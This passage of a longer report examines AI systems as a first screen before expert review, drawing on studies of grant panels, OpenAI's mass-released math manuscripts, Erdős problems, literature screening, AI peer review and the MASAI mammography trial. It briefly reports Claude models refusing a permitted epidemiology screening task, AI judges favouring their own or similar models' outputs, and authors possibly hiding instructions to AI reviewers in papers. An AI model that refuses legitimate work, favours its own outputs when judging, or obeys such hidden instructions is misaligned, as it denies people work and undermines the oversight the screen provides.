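The lone-supporter rule ranked papers by the gap between their two highest scores, adjusted for the panel's average. It did no better than chance, while taking the next papers down the ordinary ranking did clearly better. Haining Wang also paired papers with the same average score and number of reviewers, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. In the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, that reviewer's support made almost no difference (0.2 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 2.8).

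For an organisation with a few extra places, this is a good reason to start with the average score. It is much weaker evidence about rare breakthroughs. Suppose the lone-supporter rule doubled the share of top-1% papers among those it rescued, from one in a hundred to two. Moving that one extra paper from the middle of the ranking to the top would raise the average by only about half a percentile point, well within the margin of error. Two years is also too short for highly novel work to gain recognition, and Haining Wang could find no citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers.

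A score may also be a poor substitute for a real golden ticket. Since 2017, the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer in one of its programmes a single golden ticket. The reviewer must choose the proposal that most deserves it, and may draw on knowledge that the scores don't capture. Haining Wang suggests that the foundation's records could show whether proposals chosen this way do better.

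## How well AI systems work as the first screen

Editors, grant reviewers and foundation staff who screen work can each read only a limited amount. A language model can read thousands of papers a day at little cost, so an organisation that screens with AI can check every output. Whether it should trust the results depends on the kind of check and how the check's errors were measured.

### Kinds of machine screen

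The simplest machine screen is a language model that scores an output or writes a review of it. It can address any question someone can put into words, including whether a theorem is interesting. But a good score doesn't prove that the output is good, and finding out how often such scores are wrong requires comparing many of them with reference verdicts.

A *cascade* runs several checks in order of the resources they use. The first check covers everything, and each later one covers only what the previous check flags or cannot settle. In *Jev-LiteMAS*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) built a cascade for teams of AI agents. A small decision model either passes a piece of work or escalates it to a full language model, which re-examines it and explains what needs fixing. When the researchers planted errors, the small model flagged 91–95% of the corrupted cases. The cascade used 15–22% fewer language-model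 tokens (the units of text that such models process) than having the full model judge everything. However, the full model did not check the 5–9% of corrupted cases that the small model missed, and natural errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

When a good output has to pass every stage, the losses add up. Three stages that each keep 90% of the good outputs will together keep about 73% if their errors are independent, and more if they tend to reject the same good outputs.

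Many cascades escalate an output only when the cheap model reports low confidence, which works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Suppose a team accepts the cheap model's decision without further review whenever it reports at least 95% confidence. The team expects at most one in 20 of these decisions to be wrong, but if the model is right only 80% of the time in those cases, one in five will be wrong. This mismatch between confidence and accuracy is called miscalibration. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026), a review of 2,289 studies of how AI systems allocate work, lists it among the leading problems in research on choosing between models, with a figure of 75%. Only a quarter of the empirical papers in the review reported how much results varied between repeated runs.

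Formal checkers, such as proof assistants and software tests, apply fixed rules rather than judgment. A proof assistant checks a proof down to the foundations of mathematics (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026).

| Screen | What a pass establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A model's score or review | Only as much as the model's record on similar outputs supports | Whether the output is correct or valuable |
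| A cascade | The output satisfied the last check it reached | Faults that an early, cheap check overlooked |
| Software tests | The program gives the expected results in the tested cases | Other cases, security and ease of maintenance |
| A proof checker | The formal statement follows from the stated assumptions | Whether it is the intended statement, whether it is new, and whether it matters |

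### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

AI output has most obviously outpaced expert reading in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so about 9% led to a manuscript. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

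Many of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Around 45% included some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. Leech and colleagues report that 42% had a complete formal proof.

A formal proof can greatly reduce how much an expert has to read. One manuscript takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out before. The formal statement of that result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard library. An expert can read that statement and leave checking the proof to the computer.

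However, the expert does have to read those lines. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on the social network Mastodon, quotes the Xena post's count that around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code (13%) have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a screen that cleared any paper with valid Lean code would have cleared about one in eight of these main theorems without any formal check.

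Valid Lean code can also mislead by adding an unproved assumption or defining a familiar term in an unfamiliar way. Xena recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code, and notes that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release. A bug in Lean, disclosed in August 2026, affected the soundness of its checking. These problems are much narrower than those of an ordinary proof, and most call for a short inspection by someone who knows Lean.

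OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on the same construction. None of the three had Lean code, but this is weak evidence about how much Lean helps, because the withdrawals came from a single error and 55% of the papers had no Lean code.

Leech and colleagues also count 14 papers that needed repairs, which they regard as normal for frontier mathematics. Together with the withdrawals, that makes 17 of 722 papers, or 2.4%, within four days. Few people can have read many of the papers closely by then, so the share with some fault is probably well above 2.4%.

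The withdrawals also show why a screen cannot always treat outputs separately. A 62-page paper in the release proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions (Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers). The proof relies on two other new papers from the same release. An expert cannot confirm the result without them, so a screen should send all three together.

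Much less is known about what OpenAI left out. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentions statistics on the number of problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but does not mention releasing the unsuccessful attempts. For the other 3,600 or so problems, outsiders cannot tell whether the model failed or wrote some correct proofs that a later check discarded.

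A checker can't settle questions of credit either. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) covers an earlier dispute, from August, over whether OpenAI's results followed academic norms. The company took responsibility for the correctness of the work, which was not what its critics objected to. An expert still has to find out whether a valid proof is new and credits the work it builds on.

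### The Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's work on the Erdős problems shows more clearly how well an AI screen works, because mathematicians graded the solutions that passed it. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public database of them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running an AI system based on Google's Gemini model on 700 problems that the database listed as open. The system wrote solutions in ordinary mathematical prose and then screened them itself.

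| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the system | 700 |
| Problems with a solution that the AI check passed | 212 |
| Solutions on which the human graders reached a clear verdict | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |

The AI check let through 137 fundamentally flawed solutions, more than two thirds of those with a clear verdict. Another 50 solutions were valid but answered a misreading of the problem that often made it trivial. Of the 13 useful answers, five seemed to be new and eight were to problems already solved in the literature, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, also reports.

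Even this imperfect screen saved the experts work. They found one useful answer per 16 solutions they received. Without the screen, they would have found one per 54 by examining an attempt at every problem, assuming the discarded attempts contained nothing useful. The screen therefore made their time at most 3.3 times as productive.

The published counts include no expert verdicts on the other 488 problems, so the screen's recall is unknown. If the AI check rejected a correct solution to 2% of those problems, it lost about ten correct solutions and its recall was around 57%. The true number lost could easily be zero. The 13 out of 700 figure is also not the model's success rate at solving problems, because it excludes any correct solutions that the check discarded and includes eight that were already in the literature.

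Prose proofs were hard to sort partly because there was no formal checker for them. OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), a report on ten research-level problems, that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review".

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a selection of the most difficult and interesting Erdős problems still open, reports that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and forgotten by mathematicians, although a few were famous. Correct solutions are therefore likely to be much rarer among AI's attempts at famous problems than among its attempts at neglected ones. A screen that passes a manageable number of wrong solutions to neglected problems could pass almost only wrong ones to famous problems.

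### Screening research literature

A *systematic review* gathers all the studies that bear on a question. Reviewers start with thousands of titles and abstracts, drop most of them, and read the remaining papers in full, so a systematic review is a form of tiered review. Written rules define which studies qualify, which makes screening easier than deciding whether a paper is any good.

*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested language models on 16,248 articles about seven dangerous pathogens, including Ebola and Zika. Epidemiologists had already decided which articles belonged in their reviews, and those decisions served as the reference. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b screened the articles in three ways.

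| First cut, from abstracts | Second cut, from full texts | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 0.81 |
| Human | AI | 0.92 |
| None | AI | 0.89 |

The comparison favours people over AI by design, so it does not show that people make a better first cut. The reference verdict included only articles whose abstracts the human reviewers had already passed. Any relevant article they dropped at that stage was missing from the reference, so this measure could not count it as a loss. The last two rows should be almost equal, because in both the AI read the full text of every article that the humans had finally included. The gap between 0.92 and 0.89 may reflect variation between runs or the way the researchers averaged the results.

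A comparison of the two fully automated methods avoids this problem. Screening by abstract first lost about 9% of the relevant articles that the AI would have kept if it had read everything in full. Reading everything took 9.6 hours instead of 4.2, raised the cost of converting the articles to text from $37 to $303, and let more irrelevant articles through. When a machine does the reading, an extra $266 is a small price for fewer misses, so a team might do better to skip the abstract screen.

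The same researchers also tried two of Anthropic's Claude models, which refused to do the task. The researchers attribute the refusals to safety filters that reacted to epidemiological vocabulary. An organisation that uses such a model as a screen needs a rule for outputs the model refuses to assess, and the safest default is to send them to an expert.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared people and models more evenly. It used 1,131 records from a review of what people's gaze means in social situations. The lead reviewer screened all of the records, four trained student assistants divided the same records among themselves, and three language models screened them in seven runs. The lead reviewer then read 859 of the articles in full and found 316 eligible.

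| Screen | Share of records kept | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer | 42% | 83% |
| Student assistants | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4, in files of about 100 records | 44% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4, all records at once | 35% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1, in files of about 100 records | 57% | 84% |
| Lead reviewer or student assistants | 57% | 98.1% |
| Lead reviewer or GPT-5.4, in files | 57% | 97.2% |
| Either of two GPT-5.4 runs, in files | 48% | 87% |

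When given the records in files of about 100, GPT-5.4 performed about as well as either human screen. The lead reviewer spent nearly 20 hours on the task, while GPT-5.4 needed 12 to 24 minutes of a person's attention. When the same model received all the records in one file, it missed a third of the eligible ones. The researchers did not vary file size alone, so they can't be certain that it caused the drop, but a model's accuracy does not necessarily carry over to another way of running it.

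Keeping a record if it passed either human screen raised recall from about 83% to 98.1%. Pairing the lead reviewer with GPT-5.4 did almost as well, with the same number of full texts to read. This is a good argument for using AI as a second reviewer that can keep an output the first would reject, as one favourable reviewer could at the Australian funder.

All the recall figures are probably too high. The team obtained full texts only for records that at least one of four screens had kept, so any eligible records among the 209 that all four dropped were not counted. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of these, and two of the 13 might have been eligible, judging by a second look at their abstracts. The lead reviewer also made the final decisions on eligibility, which may have made that reviewer's own screening look more accurate than it was.

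Average accuracy also doesn't show how much individual decisions vary by chance. Two GPT-5.4 runs with the same instructions had nearly identical recall but disagreed on 94 records. Of the 316 eligible records, 29 (about one in eleven) passed one run and failed the other.

### Trials of AI peer review

Judging whether a paper is good is harder than judging whether it is on topic. In the largest trial so far, an AI system wrote extra reviews for AAAI's 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas et al., 2026) reports that the system wrote them all in less than a day. Authors and committee members who answered a survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones on some points, including technical accuracy.

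The survey answers are encouraging for AI as an assistant. But the AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations, so nobody can tell which papers the system would have dropped. Survey answers are also a poor measure of accuracy, because a busy reader can miss errors in a confident, detailed review.

*Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations in which an AI system commented on reviewers' drafts, pointing out vague or mistaken remarks. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. Such a system could make the expert stage more reliable, but it doesn't reduce the number of papers experts have to read.

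Agents4Science, a small online conference for AI-written research, came closer to real tiered review in 2025. Three AI models reviewed about 250 papers, and human experts then assessed the highest-ranked ones (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). The organisers accepted 48 papers. Because the experts concentrated on papers the models ranked highly, the results cannot show how many good papers the models ranked too low.

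A proper test would have an AI reviewer score every paper submitted to a conference while human committees judged them all as usual. A screen that passes half of all papers would need a recall of about 81% to do as well as a second committee, according to the model fitted to the two NeurIPS committees. At that level, the conference could avoid a great deal of reviewing, with losses no worse than those it already accepts from chance. None of these three trials provides that recall figure. Authors may also start writing for the AI reviewer once its score matters, for example by hiding instructions to it in their papers.

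### The MASAI mammography trial

The best evidence on AI as a screen comes from medicine. In Swedish breast-cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI risk score from 1 to 10 determined how many radiologists read each scan. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans.

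*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the number of cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later counted interval cancers, which are found after a clear scan and before the next one is due.

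| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not establish a reduction. It does rule out an increase of 20% or more, as the researchers had set out to do, so AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

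The follow-up makes this much stronger evidence than a study of agreement. If researchers had taken the standard group's 262 detected cancers as the truth and tested whether an AI flagged the same scans, an AI that agreed perfectly with the radiologists would have scored 100% while missing all 93 cancers that appeared later. Those later cancers came to light whether or not any reader had suspected them, so they provide a check that doesn't depend on the readers' opinions. Because the women were randomly assigned, the two groups differed only by chance, and researchers could compare their interval cancers fairly.

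Interval cancers are still an imperfect count of misses, because some grow so quickly that no reader could have seen them on the earlier scan. Some of the extra cancers found with AI might never have caused harm, in which case finding them did not help the patient. The trial also can't separate the effect of allocating radiologists' time from the effect of the marks the AI put on the scans.

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan, and the AI determined which scans got a second reading. MASAI therefore supports using AI to decide how much expert review each output gets, but it didn't test a screen that leaves some outputs with no expert review. Few uses of tiered review have comparable follow-up.

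### When the screen shares the producer's errors

In MASAI, the AI checked mammograms. A screen for AI outputs often checks the work of a model much like itself, so the two may make correlated errors. The faults left in a finished output are those the first model failed to notice while writing it, and a second copy of that model is likely to miss many of them too.

The gaze study provides the data to measure this for two screens. The first GPT-5.4 run missed 55 of the 316 eligible records. The table shows how other screens did on those 55, calculated from Figalová and colleagues' figures for each pair.

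| Second screen | Share of all 316 that it missed | Share of the 55 that it missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 again | 17% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 | 23% | 38% |
| Student assistants | 18% | 36% |
| Lead reviewer | 17% | 16% |

If errors were independent, the two columns would match, as they nearly do for the lead reviewer. The same model run a second time missed 17% of the eligible records overall but 73% of the ones it had missed the first time. A model from another company did much better on those records, but still worse than on the whole set. The students also did worse on them, perhaps because some abstracts gave any screener little information. The lead reviewer's errors may look independent partly because the lead reviewer decided which records were eligible. The counts also leave out any eligible records that all four original screens dropped, so the real overlap is probably larger for every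 pair.

These figures compare two screens that looked at the same records, whereas a producer and its screen do different jobs. They still give an idea of how much shared blind spots could matter. In the earlier worked example, the screen caught 160 of 200 faulty outputs, or 80%. If it shared the producer's blind spots as much as one GPT-5.4 screen shared another's, it would catch 27%, or 54. A team that measured the screen's recall on faults from other sources, such as human errors or planted faults, would still find 80% and would not learn that the screen missed most of the producer's faults.

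Two other studies suggest that the problem extends well beyond copies of one model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

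A model may also favour its own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models scored their own summaries of news articles above summaries that people judged equally good. The study used older models, and the strength of the preference may differ on other tasks. A screen with this bias would pass some weak work from similar models and reject some good work by people or unfamiliar systems.

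In the Erdős project, the same system wrote and checked the solutions, and its check passed 50 answers to questions that Erdős had not meant to ask. A system that has misread a problem will probably make the same error when it checks the answer. The graders had their own understanding of the problem and could see the mistake.

Using a model from a different company as the screen is the cheapest precaution, and the gaze study suggests that it removes much of the overlap in mistakes. The advantage may shrink if the best models continue to make similar mistakes. A proof checker avoids this overlap when checking the logical steps, because it doesn't interpret the argument. But if one model writes both the proof and its formal statement, a misreading of the problem can end up in both, and the checker will accept them.

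## Which outputs to send to the experts

A screen gives each output a score, but a team still has to decide which scores earn an expert's time. With the same scores and the same number of expert hours, one team may read the most promising outputs and another the most doubtful ones, and they will miss different things. Five rules are common:

| Rule | Works best when | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
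| Highest score first | Nothing goes forward unless an expert has read it | Experts mostly confirm choices the team would have made anyway |
| Greatest uncertainty first | The model's confidence tracks its accuracy | Confident mistakes never reach an expert |
| Greatest stakes first | Someone can tell in advance which outputs could do serious harm | Experts read important outputs that are almost certainly sound |
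| By type of work | Some types are much easier to check than others | A simple type of work makes an important claim |
| At random | The scores carry little information | Most reviews find nothing when faults are rare |

### What one review is worth

Suppose an output is faulty with probability p. Releasing a faulty output costs L, and blocking a sound one costs B. Without a review, a sensible team compares the expected cost of releasing the output, pL, with the expected cost of blocking it, (1 − p)B, and chooses the cheaper option. A perfect review removes that remaining cost. If the review itself costs c, it saves

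min(pL, (1 − p)B) − c

Expert review reduces expected loss most when releasing and blocking an output would have the same expected loss, at p = B/(L + B). If a released fault causes a loss of 100 and a blocked sound output causes a loss of 1, that point is p = 1/101, or just under 1%.

| Probability of a fault | Expected cost of releasing | Expected cost of blocking | Saving from a perfect review, before its own cost |
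|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The most useful outputs to review therefore look almost safe. An output with an even chance of being faulty is only half as useful to review, because the team would block it anyway and the review could at best recover a good output worth 1. But the screen must distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, and confirming that it can takes hundreds of expert verdicts on outputs that look fine.

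In a search for rare breakthroughs, by contrast, losing a good output is worse than accepting a bad one. If it is 100 times as bad, expert review is most useful for outputs that have about a 99% chance of being bad, so those are the ones experts should read.

The formula assumes that the team can choose whether to release or block an output nobody has read, but many organisations can't. If a journal never publishes unread papers, a review saves (1 − p)B, and its experts should start with the papers most likely to be good. If a software company ships all code that nobody blocks, a review saves pL, and its experts should start with the most suspicious code.

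### When the expert can be wrong

Let m be the share of faults that an expert misses, and f the share of sound outputs that the expert wrongly rejects. The saving still peaks at p = B/(L + B), but its peak value is multiplied by 1 − m − f. With m at 25% and f at 5%, the peak saving falls from 0.99 to 0.69.

The range of outputs worth reviewing shrinks far more. If an output has a 10% chance of being faulty and this expert clears it, the chance of a fault is still 2.8%. At these costs the team should block anything above about 1%, so it would block this output whatever the expert said, and the review would be wasted. With these figures, a review can change the decision only when the chance of a fault before review is between about 0.07% and 3.7%. Adding a second expert with independent errors, and blocking any output that either expert judges faulty, would raise the upper limit to about 13%.

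*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a simpler rule for systems that read figures from documents. Review is worthwhile only when p, the probability that a figure is wrong, is greater than r + c/L, where r is the probability that it is still wrong after review, c is the cost of a review and L is the cost of an error. If a review costs 1, an error costs 100 and the reviewer leaves 0.5% of figures wrong, review is justified only for figures with more than a 1.5% chance of being wrong. The rule leaves out the option of blocking. It also holds r constant, although a reviewer who overlooks a quarter of all errors will leave more of them in a worse batch. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) also includes the cost of review and the expert's error rate in its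 break-even point for referring a case.

### Checking near the decision line

A team with a limited number of reviews can set two cutoffs, accept outputs that score above the upper one, reject those below the lower one and send the rest to experts. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) chooses both cutoffs together to get the most from a fixed review budget, and finds that the best range to send to experts need not be centred on a probability of 50%.

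Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation*, studied aid programmes that have a limited resource to hand out, a model's estimate of who needs it, and the means to visit a few cases and find out for certain. They proved that the best cases to visit form a single band around the cutoff the programme would use if it made no visits. Cases above the band get the resource without a visit, and cases below it get nothing.

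Their model also applies to choosing among papers or programs. Suppose a screen has scored 100 outputs, and their probabilities of being good are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The team has room for 30 and enough expert time to check 10.

| Where the 10 checks go | Good outputs used, if unchecked ones can fill the other places | Good outputs used, if each one needs a check |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 25.5 | 0 |
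| The highest probabilities (90–100%) | 25.8 | 9.5 |
| Chosen at random | 26.5 | 5.0 |
| Closest to 50% | 26.9 | 5.0 |
| Around the cutoff (67–77%) | 27.4 | 7.2 |

Checking the top ten finds only 0.5 bad outputs on average, so it hardly changes the selection and does worse than checking at random. But if no output can go forward unchecked, checking the top ten is the best rule.

The cost of a check determines where the band ends. If a check costs a fifth as much as the resource, the programme should hand out the resource without checking when the probability of need is above 80%, provided it can afford to. At 80%, a check breaks even, because it costs a fifth as much as the resource and has a one-in-five chance of saving it.

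Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tested the method on landmine clearance records from a Colombian municipality where about 10% of areas were contaminated. They assumed that teams could clear 10% of the areas. With the best model and no checks, 39% of the cleared areas would have contained mines. Checking another 10% of areas near the cutoff raised this to 70%. The same approach raised accuracy from 65% to 80% in identifying people on low incomes in US census data.

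Random checks raised the figures only from 35% to 39% for landmines and from 60% to 65% for incomes. The comparison is not quite fair because the random checks used a simpler prediction model. The method also assumes that a check is never wrong, which is more realistic for a landmine survey than for peer review.

The gains are much smaller in peer review. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026) propose that conferences give their spare reviews to papers near the acceptance line. A language model compares pairs of papers before reviewing starts, and the organisers use its ranking to pick the 30% that look borderline. In a test on 1,000 papers from the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, 41% of the papers picked this way were borderline by the human scores, compared with 30% for a random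 pick.

An extra review also seldom changes the outcome. Epstein and colleagues removed one review at a time and used a statistical model to predict whether the decision would change. The predicted decision changed only 2.4 percentage points more often for borderline papers than for others. For a conference with 30,000 papers and 9,000 spare reviews, they estimate that targeting borderline papers would improve about 24 more decisions than assigning the reviews at random. The uncertainty in the 2.4 points alone gives a range of 3 to 45, and the estimate treats every changed decision as an improvement. Even a model that identified borderline papers perfectly would raise the gain to only about 150 decisions.

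Landmines and papers differ largely because a survey settles whether a field contains mines, while another review of a paper adds one more noisy opinion. Borderline papers also tend to be of similar quality, so accepting the wrong one does little harm. Checking borderline cases is most useful when an expert can uncover a large hidden difference, such as a broken proof in a paper that otherwise looks publishable.

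### Referring the cases a model is unsure about

A team can also send experts the cases in which a model reports low confidence, as many cascades do. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a model got 7.3% of 1,218 test questions wrong. Setting aside the least confident fifth of its answers cut the error rate among the rest to 2.6%. An expert reading that fifth would see about 64 of the 89 errors, compared with about 18 in a random fifth, which is three and a half times as many for the same effort.

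Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, add a guarantee. Their method labels a set of items so that, with 95% probability, the share of wrong labels stays below a chosen target, such as 5%:

1. An AI model labels every item and reports how uncertain it is about each one.
2. Experts label a random sample, which shows how fast errors build up as one accepts less certain AI labels.
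3. The method sets a cutoff for uncertainty that keeps the total error within the target, with a margin for sampling error.
4. Experts label every item above the cutoff, and the AI labels stand for the rest.

| Task | Error rate with AI labels alone | Expert labels saved at a 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 38% | 14% |
| Misinformation | 19% | 18% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 25% | 28% |
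| Objects in photographs | 22% | 60% |

The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence poorly predicts which labels are correct, because experts then have to label more items. A fixed cutoff has no such guarantee. When Candès and colleagues accepted every label with a reported uncertainty below 10%, the total error was 10% for the global-warming headlines and 3% for the news articles.

However, the guarantee covers the whole set and counts every expert label as correct, so errors can still be common among the labels no expert checked. A 5% target for 1,000 news articles allows 50 errors, and all 50 could be among the 140 or so articles that the AI labelled. This is a realistic worry because GPT-4o, the model used for the three text tasks, reported less than 10% uncertainty on about 18% of the news articles and was wrong on about one in six of those. GPT-4o is now an old model, and even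 with the models of that time, choosing the better of two for each article raised the saving from 14% to 42%.

Jung and colleagues guarantee that agreement with human judges will reach a target among the verdicts that an AI judge does not escalate. This is closer to what a team needs to know about unread outputs. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out that the method assumes agreement rises with the judge's confidence. They found that this was not always true when GPT-4 was the judge. When they trained a separate model to estimate confidence, agreement reached the target more often.

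A language-model judge's confidence may be least reliable on the outputs that most need expert review. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when assessing prose without a reference answer, every language-model judge it tested was confident but performed close to chance. A rule that sends experts only the cases where the judge is uncertain would therefore show them few of those mistakes.

### Stakes and ease of repair

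Ranking outputs by suspicion alone ignores how much harm each error would do. If unread outputs go into use, the team should rank them by pL, the probability of a fault times the loss it would cause. An output with a 0.1% chance of a loss of 10,000 has a pL of 10, so it ranks above one with a 50% chance of a loss of 10, which has a pL of 5. Ranking by L alone would fill the experts' time with critical code that other people have already tested thoroughly.

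Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, also consider how easily a reviewer could fix the error. Their score multiplies the chance of an error by its severity and ease of correction, then divides by the cost of review. They tested it on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, with enough time to review 144.

Ranking by suspicion alone and ranking by the combined score both filled nearly all 144 places with wrong answers. But a reviewer could use the available evidence to correct only about 43 of the errors found by the suspicion ranking, compared with about 102 of those found by the combined score.

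The combined score left more of the serious errors unreviewed. It sent reviewers nearly all the answers with wrong numbers, which are easy to correct, but none of the 60 answers that distorted the scope of a finding. Park and colleagues gave no credit for withholding an answer that a reviewer could not correct. But withholding a harmful output is often all the team needs to do, so ease of repair should count for much less.

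### Sending experts part of a document

A team can also send an expert selected questions about a document instead of asking for a full review. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) divides peer review into ten aspects, including clarity, originality and the rigour of the evidence. An AI model rates all ten, and a person judges only a few.

In the simplest model, the value of asking a person about an aspect of a paper is the product of two quantities: how much human judgements of that aspect vary in ways the AI ratings don't predict, and how strongly this unexplained variation predicts the paper's overall score. If an AI model always rates clarity one point too high, there is no need to ask a person about clarity, because subtracting a point corrects the ratings. If the model gives every paper the same rating for originality, human judgement is needed as long as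 originality affects the overall score.

Tan and colleagues tested this on 3,408 conference papers by predicting each paper's average reviewer score on a scale from 1 to 10. With GPT-5-mini's ratings alone, the predictions were off by about 0.70 points on average. Adding human judgements of three aspects reduced the average error to 0.475, about the same as using human judgements of all ten (0.481).

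The method chose the same three aspects for every paper (rigour of claims and evidence, originality, and significance), so a fixed checklist would have done just as well. Asking people about the aspects where the AI was most likely to disagree with them gave clearly worse predictions.

The figures are probably optimistic, because a language model extracted the human judgements from the same reviews whose scores Tan and colleagues were predicting. When they instead used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects gave 89–95% of the benefit of all ten, down from 94–98%. They do not claim that the method saves time, since a reviewer may have to read the whole paper to judge its evidence.

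Ethics never made the shortlist, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it. A method that selects for variation will miss problems that are rare but serious, so Tan and colleagues recommend that each organisation name some aspects that a person must always judge. Adding ethics to the list required one more question per paper and barely changed prediction accuracy.

### Sorting papers by study type

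Jay Maddock and Meg Patterson, public health researchers at Texas A&M University, propose a much simpler rule for journals. AI would review more straightforward studies, such as systematic reviews and cross-sectional surveys, which question people at a single point in time. Journals would label these papers as AI-reviewed or publish them in a companion journal. Human experts would review experiments, studies that follow people over time, qualitative studies, papers on methods, and meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies. People would also check a random sample of the AI-reviewed papers (Texas A&M University, *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review*, 2026).

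An editor can apply this rule without relying on a model's confidence, and authors know in advance what kind of review they will get. Patterson accepts that the AI tier would have lower standing and sees this as a way to reward more rigorous research.

Study type is a weak guide because a study with a simple design can make a consequential claim. A survey might link a common medicine to miscarriage, and a systematic review might persuade doctors to abandon a treatment. Knowing the study type helps somewhat in estimating p in the review formula, but hardly at all in estimating L. Systematic reviews are also hard to separate from meta-analyses, because a meta-analysis often combines the studies that a systematic review has found. If the review missed some, the combined result will be wrong too.

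An editor could fix much of this by sending human experts every paper whose main claim would change what doctors or officials do, whatever the study's design. Somebody would have to read each claim, but that takes only a minute or two.

The proposal also depends on how well AI reviews the simpler papers. Patterson describes AI reviews as comparable to human ones so far, but wants further testing. Tan and colleagues found, however, that GPT-5-mini recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers (96%) that the conferences had rejected. It is a small model, and a paper that a selective conference rejects may still be sound, but at that acceptance rate it was hardly screening the papers.

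### Drawing lots near the line

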